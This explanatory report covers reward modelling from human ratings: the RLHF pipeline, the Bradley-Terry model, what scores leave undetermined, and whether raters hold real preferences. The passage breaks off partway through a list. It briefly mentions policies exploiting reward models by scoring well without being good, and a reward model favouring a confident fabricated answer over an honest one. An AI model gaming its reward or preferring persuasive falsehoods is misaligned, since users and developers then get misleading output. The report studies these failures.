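# What preference data can and cannot reveal about underlying values: reward modelling from human ratings

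## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for one to recover values?

A reward model is a function, today almost always a neural network, that gives behaviour a numerical score. Developers fit it to human judgements, such as which of two answers to a question is better, and then use it to score new cases that no person has looked at. They mainly use reward models to train chatbots and other systems built on large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, because this training involves far more answers than anyone could pay people to read. The people who supply the judgements have various names in the literature. This report calls them "raters" and their judgements "preference data".

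Reward modelling exists because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to give a high score when the scrambling is going well. Chatbots pose the same problem. Lambert notes in his textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

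It is less clear what the fitted model encodes, and researchers describe it in quite different terms. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, call reward models "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, said only that the system they built at OpenAI followed the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and declined to call these preferences "human values". Knowing how a reward model is trained helps in judging which description is more accurate.

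### The pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues published the steps they used to build InstructGPT, which makes it a good example. They began with GPT-3, a base model, meaning a language model that has only learned to predict text from the internet. Raters wrote example answers to some of a set of about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to imitate answers like these.

Next, the researchers collected between four and nine answers to each of a further 33,000 prompts, mostly from the tuned model. A rater ranked the answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. About 40 contractors did the work.

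To fit the reward model, the researchers took a copy of the tuned model, removed the last layer (the part that picks the next word) and had the network output a single number, or score, instead. Training adjusts the network to give the higher score to the answer the rater preferred in each pair. The gap between two scores represents the log odds that a rater will choose the first answer over the second, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing the first divided by the chance of choosing the second.

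The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI did this with 31,000 prompts that had no human judgements attached. It also added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a language model trained hard enough against a reward model can find answers that score well without being good.

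Reward model scores also have simpler uses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had some of their models generate several candidate replies, usually 16, and used the reward model to select among them. A developer can also train a model on the answers that score well, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents as a natural step before full reinforcement learning. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. Christian and colleagues note that these methods capture equivalent preference relationships from the data, so the question of what the data reveal applies to them too.

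### Three kinds of judgement

Comparisons are the most common kind of preference data. In Anthropic's study, a rater chatted with the system, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. Other raters tried to provoke the system into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Raters could also mark how strong each preference was, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

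A rating puts one answer on a scale. InstructGPT's raters rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7. OpenAI used these ratings to evaluate its models, and trained the reward model on the rankings. Developers can turn ratings into comparisons afterwards. One method Lambert describes pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

In a permissibility judgement, a person decides whether a single act is acceptable. Moral questions often take this form (may a doctor lie to keep a patient's hopes up?), and so do some everyday ones. Ouyang and colleagues, again for evaluation, had raters answer yes or no to whether a reply was "inappropriate for customer assistant" and whether it gave harmful advice. They had earlier asked whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but stopped because raters had to speculate about how someone would later use the text.

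Preference and permissibility judgements carry different information. A rater who prefers one reply to another may think both are fine, or both terrible. Lambert makes a similar point about correctness, noting that the chosen answer is often just the less incorrect of the two. A permissibility judgement records whether the rater finds an act acceptable, but if two acts are both acceptable, it doesn't show which one the rater thought better.

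### Three things "learning human values" could mean

People who talk about learning values from preference data may have any of three aims, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving the others.

The most modest aim for a reward model is to predict the next judgement. This aim can be clearly tested, and reward models do reasonably well. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues tested whether the gap between two responses' scores gave the right probability that raters would choose the higher-scoring one. For models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the predicted and actual rates matched very closely.

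A more demanding aim is to recover how much the rater values each option. Suppose a rater ranks three answers as bad, decent and excellent. If she values them at 0, 6 and 10, a system that reliably gives the decent answer serves her better than one that tosses a coin between bad and excellent, which averages 5. If she values them at 0, 3 and 10, the coin toss serves her better. Her ranking is the same in both cases. Since reinforcement learning pushes up the average score, a reward model that ranks the answers correctly but gets the gaps between them wrong can lead a system to take gambles that the rater would hate.

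The most ambitious aim is to recover the principle behind her judgement, which is the general reason or rule that explains it and settles cases she has not seen. Most people would probably expect this from a machine that had "learned their values".

A reward model can predict all of a rater's verdicts without learning the principle behind them. Suppose a rater judges a thousand stories about broken promises. She holds that you may break a promise only if the person you made it to would release you from it. In these stories, people would release you exactly when keeping the promise would do more harm than good, as when you miss a lunch to help at a car crash. A model that scores each act purely by the harm it does or prevents will match her verdict on all thousand stories, and on any number of new ones of the same sort. But suppose you promised to look after a friend's letters, and the friend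 has died and would never have released you. Keeping the promise is a nuisance, and nobody alive will suffer if you stop, so the model scores stopping as acceptable, while the rater thinks it is wrong. Another thousand stories like the first would not have revealed this difference, because her principle and the model's rule give the same verdict on all of them.

Bai and colleagues found a messier example of this when they tested their reward model on comparisons that had a correct answer. The model got 86% right, compared with a human average of 75% reported by other researchers. But it made three mistakes with great confidence, each time scoring a polished but misleading reply above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a search. In the other, it claims to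 have consulted a government website and says there are 270 electors in total (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win). The model scored the false reply much higher, even though Anthropic had told its raters that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest replies.

The researchers' explanation is that people had written the false reply by hand, while the reward model had trained only on text from language models, so the example was unlike its training data. That may well be right, but Anthropic had not expected its raters to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred replies with dead links. So the model may instead have predicted correctly that a busy rater would choose the confident answer. In that case the model predicted well but missed a commitment to honesty that the raters may have held sincerely and applied only where checking was easy.

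### Revealed preference

The idea of inferring values from choices is older than computers that could do it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without guessing what goes on in shoppers' heads. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded the pears, her purchase reveals that she prefers the apples. The theory rules out her then buying the pears on a day when she could have afforded the apples. Later economists proved that if a person's choices are consistent enough, there is a utility function, which gives each basket of goods a score, such that she behaves as if she were picking the highest-scoring basket within her budget. The scores summarise her choices, and the theory doesn't require them to match the strength of any feeling.

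Reward modelling keeps Samuelson's step from choices to scores, though it allows for noise: real raters do reverse themselves, so the model predicts the chance of a choice, using a formula that Christiano and colleagues took from statistics and psychology. There is a bigger difference, which is easy to overlook. The shopper pays for the apples and eats them. A rater who clicks on a reply pays nothing for it and usually never has to live with the result, so what she reveals is closer to an opinion than to a purchase. (Whether even real choices are good evidence of what people value is a dispute of its own.)

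A more closely related method in computer science is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from watching someone perform a task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes learning from preferences as also inferring a hidden human reward, but from comparisons instead of demonstrations.

### History, 2017 to 2022

Christiano and colleagues brought the method to deep neural networks in 2017, on tasks without language. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and said which was better. They could also call a tie or mark the clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers dropped the pairs marked impossible to compare. Each answer typically took three to five seconds. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which it is hard to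 write a reward by hand. The researchers treated the fitted reward as a "latent factor" that explains the judgements, but this was a modelling assumption rather than a finding about the contractors.

In 2022, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant applied this approach to open-ended text. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Anthropic let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and updated its reward model with new comparisons roughly every week. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers on learning from human feedback and found it still unclear how to collect such feedback well for highly subjective preferences and values.

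### Where human judgements stand in current training

In 2026, reward models fitted to human preferences are one of several sources of reward. The 2025 version of Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* already describes RLHF as one component of post-training, the work that turns a base model into a usable product.

Developers often use a computer to check answers where possible, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses rewards based on such checks, called "verifiable rewards", alongside human feedback and written rubrics. It adds that developers must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style or length. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply broadly but need preference supervision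 and can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check.

For everything else, an AI judge can replace the human rater. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early case, used human comparisons for helpfulness and AI feedback for harmlessness. AI judges get questions much like those given to people. In one prompt from *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge acts as an expert rater and answers yes or no to whether a response is harmful. In another, it predicts which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote, which is a pure case of the prediction aim.

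Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many newcomers skip human data because it is hard work to collect (he puts one of the smaller contracts at around $500,000). The companies' own documents show only that they still use human raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes post-training as aiming at the values in a written constitution, and also mentions paid workers who help through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, but the entry does not separate human from AI sources.

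A rubric is a list of criteria for a given prompt, such as factual correctness or tone, against which a judge model marks each answer. It puts the reasons for a mark in writing, but somebody has to choose the criteria. One current approach is to learn them from preference data, as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does for long research reports. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write the rubric and another to judge by it. It rewards both when the verdict matches the recorded preference, so a rubric that picks the preferred answer for reasons the rater never had would score just as well.

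## What do comparisons and ratings fix about the learned score?

A rater's click records only which of two answers they chose, so developers need a rule that connects clicks to scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model

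The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from a hidden "strength" for each option. The chance that a rater picks A over B is A's strength divided by the two strengths added together. If the score r(A) is the natural logarithm of A's strength, this becomes

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ is the logistic curve. It gives a probability of 50% for a score gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for 2 and 95% for 3, and it never quite reaches 100%. The gap between two scores is the log odds of the choice.

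Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe the assumptions about raters behind this formula. Each time a rater looks at an answer, she values it at its score plus random noise, and she picks the answer she values more at that moment. The noise has the same spread for every answer.

To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they maximise the logarithm of that probability, which is a sum with one term per comparison:

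log-likelihood = sum of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A score gap of 1 contributes −0.31 to the sum if it is in the right direction and −1.31 if it is in the wrong direction, so wrong predictions lower the sum more than correct ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression applied to differences in score.

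Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The log odds are about 1 and 2, so if C scores 0, B scores 2 and A scores 3. The gap between A and C is 3, so the model predicts that raters will choose A over C about 95% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer, since 2.7 to 1 times 7.3 to 1 is about 20 to 1, or about 95%.

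This prediction would fail if raters chose A over C only 80% of the time, because no three scores would then fit all the choices. That could easily happen if raters looked at accuracy when comparing A with B and at tone when comparing A with C. So when a reward model fits its comparisons well, that is evidence that raters chose as if they were using a single score, though they could have done so for many different reasons.

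### Scores have no zero

Adding 10 to every score in the example gives A, B and C scores of 13, 12 and 10. The gaps are still 1 and 2, so every choice is as likely as before. The comparisons therefore do not determine where zero lies, and a score of 3 carries no information by itself.

Chatbot scores have a separate zero for every prompt, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. Say that A, B and C are answers to a question about tax, and that other comparisons put three poems at 5, 4 and 1. No rater chose between a poem and a tax answer, so the scores would fit the data just as well if 10 were added to the poems alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves in general that any constant depending only on the prompt drops out of the likelihood. A neural network does give the poems and the tax answers definite scores, since it uses the same weights for both, but the difference between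 a poem's 5 and a tax answer's 3 comes from the network and its training rather than from any rater's comparison of the two.

Researchers can work around this. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined which social groups' opinions seven reward models favoured. For each survey question, Elle converted the scores for the possible answers into shares that add up to one, so a constant added to all the scores for that question cancels out.

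The free constant is also what makes direct preference optimisation possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this method, which skips the separate reward model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model has an exact best solution for any reward function:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

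Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to one. Solving for the score gives

r = β log(new probability / old probability) + β log Z

Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between their scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only that difference. Developers can therefore put the difference into the log-likelihood and adjust the language model directly. This method relies on the same assumption about how raters choose, and it leaves the same constants undetermined. *Direct Preference Optimization* has the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", which is right if the reward is understood to have no fixed zero point.

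### The scale comes from inconsistency

The gap between A and B in the example is 1 because raters chose B 27 times in 100. If they had chosen B only 5 times, the gap would be 3. Nobody asked the raters how much better A was, so the noise in their choices sets the unit of the score.

The Bradley-Terry model measures how reliably a rater distinguishes two answers and treats this as how much the difference is worth to her. Suppose two raters care equally about the difference between A and B, but one works carefully and picks A 95% of the time, while the other is tired and picks it 73% of the time. If the model is fitted to each rater separately, the careful rater's score gap is three times as large. The same problem can arise with a single rater. Suppose one pair of answers differs only by an obvious typo, while in another pair one answer gives safe medical advice and the other gives dangerous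 advice. If she picks the better answer 99% of the time in both pairs, both gaps are 4.6, though she surely thinks the medical advice matters more.

A rater who never contradicts herself creates a different problem. If she picks A over B 100 times out of 100, a score gap of 3 predicts her choices fairly well, a gap of 5 predicts them better (a 99.3% probability per choice), and a gap of 10 better still. Because a larger gap always fits better, the fitted size depends on when the developer stopped training, or on a penalty that keeps scores small. The developer can learn the order of the options from such a rater, but nothing about the distances between them.

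So noisy choices contain more information than perfect ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove this for unlimited data, and add that it depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Fang and colleagues show how much work that assumption does. They consider a model in which each answer has its own amount of noise, s, as well as its own score:

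P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, used here in place of the logistic function σ. Doubling every score and every noise level leaves the fraction inside Φ unchanged, so every predicted choice stays the same. The Bradley-Terry model has a definite scale only because it fixes the noise level in advance.

### Acceptability cutoffs

Suppose a rater is asked whether it is better for a manager who has to cut costs to dismiss an employee who is on sick leave or one who has just complained about harassment. She picks the first 95% of the time but thinks both are wrong. Asked whether it is better to visit a friend in hospital or send flowers, she picks the visit 95% of the time and thinks both are fine. The score gap is about 3 in both cases. More comparisons won't reveal that she thinks both options are wrong in one case and fine in the other,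 because that difference lies entirely in the constant that comparisons don't determine.

One way to find out is to ask her whether each act is permissible. The usual model for yes-or-no verdicts is another logistic curve:

P(permissible) = σ(r − c)

Here c is her acceptability cutoff. She calls an act permissible half the time when its score equals the cutoff, and more often as the score rises above it. (The cutoff applies to the total score. A feature threshold, beyond which a rater ignores further differences in one attribute of a case, is something else.)

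Only the difference between the score r and the cutoff c is identifiable. Suppose a rater accepts a white lie 73% of the time, so that r − c is 1. She could give it a score of 2 and have a cutoff of 1, or she could value it less, at 1, and be more lenient, with a cutoff of 0. Similarly, a rater who condemns an act more often than another rater does may think less of the act or may be stricter about everything. Repeated ratings of that one act cannot distinguish these explanations.

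Verdicts on several acts narrow this down. If she accepts one act 88% of the time and another 27%, with the same cutoff for both, the acts' scores differ by 3. If she condemns white lies more often than other raters do but agrees with them about everything else, general strictness can't be the reason.

Rating scales work the same way, with more cutoffs. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out the standard version, the ordered logit model. It has one cutoff for each step up the scale, in increasing order, and

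P(rating of k or lower) = σ(c(k) − r)

The chance of a particular rating is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula. On a scale of "bad", "acceptable" and "good" with cutoffs at 0 and 2, an answer with a score of 1 has a 27% chance of "bad", 46% of "acceptable" and 27% of "good". Lowering the score and both cutoffs by 1 leaves these chances unchanged. Enough ratings therefore determine only the distances between the score and each cutoff, and between the cutoffs. The distances between cutoffs can be useful because the steps on a scale are rarely equal. For example, a rater who almost never gives full marks has a top cutoff far above the rest.

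*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model of this kind on user feedback that rates single answers on four levels, without assuming that the levels are equally spaced. But its final score for an answer is the model's expected level, an average that treats the levels as equally spaced.

Developers who average raw ratings have the same problem, and they also mix differences in raters' strictness with differences in answer quality. If a strict rater gives the better of two answers 3 out of 5 and a lenient rater gives the worse one 4, the worse answer scores higher. Turning each rater's own ratings into comparisons is safer, because her strictness affects both answers. But this discards the level of the ratings, so a 2 against a 1 is treated the same as a 5 against a 4. A developer can keep a level by binarising, for instance by counting 4 and 5 as good and everything else as bad. But the developer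 then chooses the cutoff, and a dreadful answer and a mediocre one can get the same label.

### Asking how much better

Raters can also grade how much better or worse one response is than another. Afsharrad and colleagues used two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which raters chose among seven grades from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Other developers had already used such grades by adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula by hand. The makers of the language model Llama 2, for example, tried requiring an extra gap between the two scores of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues objected that these numbers had no justification. They applied the ordered model to the gap between the two scores and learned the cutoffs from the data.

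Grades can reveal something about distances even when the rater is perfectly consistent. In the earlier example, the rater's values for a bad, a decent and an excellent answer might be 0, 6 and 10, or 0, 3 and 10. If she calls decent "significantly better" than bad but excellent only "slightly better" than decent, and uses the words the same way for both pairs, then the lower gap is bigger, and a sure decent answer serves her better than the coin toss between a bad and an excellent one. Grades still don't determine the unit of the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a set of scores and cutoffs puts every example in the right grade, multiplying all the scores and cutoffs by any number above 1 fits even better, so they had to add a penalty on large cutoffs.

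Their results are good, but less uniform than they suggest in their summary. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their main method beat all three hand-adjusted formulas in three of six combinations of dataset and base model, and lost to at least one of them in the other three. They also report that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 0.5, against 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Gaps that small would be valuable in reinforcement learning, where confident errors do the most damage. But some of the reduction may come from the penalty, which shrinks all the gaps, including those for pairs the model ranks correctly.

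In one check, they moved grades by one level, as a harsher or kinder set of raters might, and retrained the model. Even with every label moved, the RewardBench average stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the clean data, because the learned cutoffs had absorbed the change. This is convenient for a developer who only needs a ranking, but it leaves the same ambiguity as before for someone who wants to know how harsh the raters were.

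### Comparisons and verdicts together

Combining comparisons with verdicts of acceptable or unacceptable locates the line between the two on the scale that comparisons produce, and lets us check whether there is only one line. Suppose a rater accepts a doctor's comforting lie 73% of the time and a car dealer's exaggeration 73% of the time. If she used a single cutoff, the two acts would have equal scores, and she would pick each half the time when asked which is better. If she instead picks the doctor's lie 88% of the time, its score is 2 higher, and so is the cutoff she applies to it, which means she holds doctors to a higher standard. Neither verdicts nor comparisons alone could reveal this. The inference assumes that her choices and verdicts are equally noisy, which may not be true.

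Even then, we can't distinguish a rater who values every act less by the same amount from one who is stricter about every act. It isn't clear that there is any difference between them.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, collect both judgements with a single question. A rater sees two answers and may choose either one or reject both. Rejection has a score of its own, which depends on the prompt, since people tolerate small errors in a poem more readily than in a factual answer. If R is an answer's score minus the score of rejection, then

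P(choose answer 1) = e^R(1) / (1 + e^R(1) + e^R(2))

R is the log odds of choosing the answer over rejecting everything. This gives zero a meaning, because answers above it are more acceptable than not. The model never estimates the cutoff separately, so R still combines the rater's strictness with how much she values the answer. Rho and Lee mention that raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, a related dataset, could mark that neither response was valid. Those judgements would have fixed a zero, but the dataset's creators left them out of training.

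Rho and Lee tested the idea by having a small language model continue the openings of film reviews, with the aim of making them positive. A sentiment classifier with added noise replaced the human rater, so the experiment shows how the method works when its assumptions hold, not how people behave. With one continuation for each of 1,000 prompts, the reward model wrongly accepted 104 bad ones. When it picked the best of 32 continuations, average quality rose, but so did the number of bad continuations it accepted, to 210. Every estimated score contains some error, and the highest of 32 scores is often one that the error has inflated. The reject option had already given this reward model its zero, so knowing in principle where the line lies isn't enough to prevent these mistakes. Rho and Lee then raised the score required for acceptance as the number of candidates grew, and checked after every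 16. Wrong acceptances fell to 63, and average quality dropped slightly.

Developers can also shift the score's zero point by accident. In machine learning, they often resample data to even out categories that occur at different rates. Suppose raters reject both answers 10% of the time, and a developer resamples the data so that these rejections make up a third of it. By Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias, every answer's score drops by 1.5. An answer that raters would choose over rejection 73% of the time then appears to have a 38% chance of being chosen. The answers keep the same ranking, so a test based on comparisons would not reveal the mistake.

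A button for ties looks similar, but it gives different information. A tie means that two answers are about equally good, and both may be terrible. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from adding ties to the Bradley-Terry model, and asks for more human data that includes them. The formula matters here. *EmoPrefer* (2025), which ranks AI models by their wins, losses and ties, adds a constant for ties to the sum of the two strengths:

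P(tie) = b / (strength 1 + strength 2 + b)

This is the same formula as Rho and Lee's, with a tie in place of a rejection. It implies that two strong competitors tie less often than two weak ones, which is natural for rejections but odd for ties. Older formulas avoid this by making the chance of a tie depend only on the gap in strength. We can't tell from the formula what a rater meant by the third button, because that depends on the question she was answering.

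Fang and colleagues use yes-or-no verdicts to solve their problem with noise. They add two "anchor" labels to each answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low bar and one for whether it exceeds a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If an answer clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, its score must be 1 and its noise level 1. If it clears the low bar only 69% of the time and the high bar still 50%, its score is still 1 but its noise level is 2. The two percentages are enough to work out both the score and the noise level, measured in units of the distance between the bars.

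In tests on one dataset, MultiPref, the anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73% to between 78% and 82%. But the anchor labels came from an existing reward model and from AI judges, because preference datasets seldom include such labels from people. Part of the gain may therefore come from the stronger models that supplied the labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a related approach and trains a model to predict a distribution over levels of quality. It shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of such models under particular assumptions about the distribution.

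### What unlimited data would leave open

Real datasets are small, but even unlimited data would leave some ambiguity about the reward function. Skalse and colleagues worked out what would remain ambiguous. They studied tasks with many steps, such as a robot moving through a building, where the reward function assigns a number to each step and raters compare stretches of behaviour by their total reward (with later rewards counting for a little less). They grouped together all reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, so no amount of data can pick out the right function within a group. This does no harm if every function in the group leads to the same trained behaviour.

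The size of the groups depends on what raters compare. Suppose they make noisy Bradley-Terry choices between all possible stretches of behaviour, including single steps and the empty stretch in which nothing happens. The data then determine the reward of every step that can occur. They also fix the zero point of the reward scale, because the empty stretch has a total reward of exactly zero and so serves the same purpose as Rho and Lee's reject option.

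If raters see only complete runs from a starting point, a new ambiguity appears, called potential shaping. For example, a fitted reward could give the robot 5 extra points for entering the kitchen and take them back when it leaves, or gradually while it stays. These changes cancel over a complete run, so comparisons of complete runs can't reveal them, and they don't affect which behaviour is best. But anyone reading the fitted reward step by step would wrongly conclude that the raters liked the kitchen.

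With perfectly consistent comparisons, the groups are larger. In some environments the data determine only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero, not their relative sizes. Consistent raters can reveal relative sizes if they choose between gambles, for instance between a sure decent outcome and a coin toss. Skalse and colleagues show that such choices determine the reward up to potential shaping, the choice of unit, and steps the robot could never reach. Their result applies a classic finding about utility in economics to rewards. Developers of chatbot reward models hardly ever ask raters about gambles.

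Combining two kinds of data helps when each determines something about the learned score that the other doesn't, as comparisons and verdicts do. All of these results assume that raters choose by the rule in the model. Raters who make systematic errors violate that assumption, and collecting more data won't correct the problem.

### When the ambiguity changes behaviour

Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of this ambiguity is harmless if the only goal is to find the best behaviour in the environment where the data came from. For example, a chatbot answering a tax question chooses among answers to that question, so adding the prompt's free constant to all their scores doesn't change which answer is best. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out the proof that, with a bonus for keeping answers varied, two reward functions that differ only by such constants have the same best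 policy.

The constants do matter when someone uses the scores for another purpose. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring 10% of all answers as training data may end up with mostly poems because the network happens to give poems high scores. A product that shows only answers scoring above 2 will apply a stricter standard to some topics than to others, with no basis in the raters' judgments.

The choice of unit is usually harmless too. The formula for the best solution uses the score r and the penalty β only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty, which developers adjust anyway.

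Errors in the relative distances between scores are more serious, because they can change the trained model's behavior even when the rankings are right. If the starting model gives the bad, decent and excellent answers a third of the time each and β is 5, scores of 0, 6 and 10 lead the trained model to give the decent answer 28% of the time and the excellent one 63%. Scores of 0, 3 and 10 rank the answers identically, but the figures become 18% and 72%. Elle's claim that training with any two reward models that encode the same rankings "will yield the same outcomes" is therefore too strong. Rankings are enough only if the system can pick the best outcome with certainty and no penalty discourages it from doing so.

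An agent often can't be certain what its actions will do. A command to clean up a disk may free some space or delete someone's photographs, and whether the agent should run it depends on how bad losing the photographs would be compared with how good freeing the space would be. Skalse and colleagues note that when actions have uncertain results, even perfectly consistent comparisons don't contain enough information to find the best behaviour.

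Using a learned reward in a new environment is even harder. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from watching an expert act may give no information about any action whose possible results have become more or less likely. This is because the expert's choices depend only on the average reward of each action, and many different rewards for the individual results have the same average. Comparisons of the results avoid that problem, but they place no limit on the reward of an event that was impossible in training. Such an event, like the agent gaining access to a live bank account, may become possible once people start to use the system.

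## Do ratings record preferences that raters already hold?

The Bradley-Terry model and its relatives assume that a rater values each answer at some level and reports this with some noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, split this into the assumptions that the rater has a preference about what she is judging and that the task captures it. Either can be false. A rater with no view about two answers must still click on one to reach the next pair, and her click looks the same in the data as anyone else's.

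Ghafouri and colleagues deliberately use "may" in their paper's subtitle, "RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences". They accept that the assumptions hold well enough for many tasks, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about questions of value that a rater may never have thought about, such as whether a reply about politics is neutral or whether a request is harmful.

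### What survey researchers and psychologists found

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse looked at surveys in which the same people answered the same political questions more than once. On several issues, a person's first answer was a poor predictor of the second. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on these issues and had picked an answer more or less at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes a great deal when "don't know" is an option.

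The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made preference to report, so they build one while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In gambling experiments from 1971, people who chose bet A over bet B often put a higher price on B. This is a problem for reward modelling, because comparisons and ratings belong on one scale only if both kinds of question draw out the same preference. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate.

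A preference that a rater forms only when asked can still be informative, unlike a non-attitude, where she has no tendency to favour either reply. If she would pick reply A in 75% of the situations in which we might ask her, she has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible.

Raters with firm preferences can also choose differently because they interpret the question differently. Suppose a user has just lost his job, and raters must choose the more helpful of two replies. One reply lists the benefits he can claim, and the other is kind and asks how he is coping. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will pick the first, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will pick the second. They may not disagree about what the man needs. Each would give the same answer again next week, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal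 the misunderstanding. A developer would have to ask them what they take "helpful" to mean, and then make the question clearer.

### Looking for repeats in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for signs of these problems. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100 during conversations. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset built to study disagreement, 100 raters in the United States scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same rater had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

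Both percentages are hard to interpret. Almost all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the rest, the rater was scoring two different replies, so it was reasonable to give them different scores. An appendix that repeats the count at the same similarity threshold also has very different totals, with 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of these pairs differ in harmfulness. In one of the four, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school holds about its pupils. A rater who scored the second prompt 20 points higher did what the researchers expected, but still counts towards the 36%.

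The three remaining pairs are a fairer test because the researchers judged that both prompts in each pair ask for the same thing in different words. Raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. It's hard to see what principle could justify that gap, though a smaller one might be reasonable, since the first request sounds more like sabotage.

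The researchers also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater had scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points differently. They sorted these by hand:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
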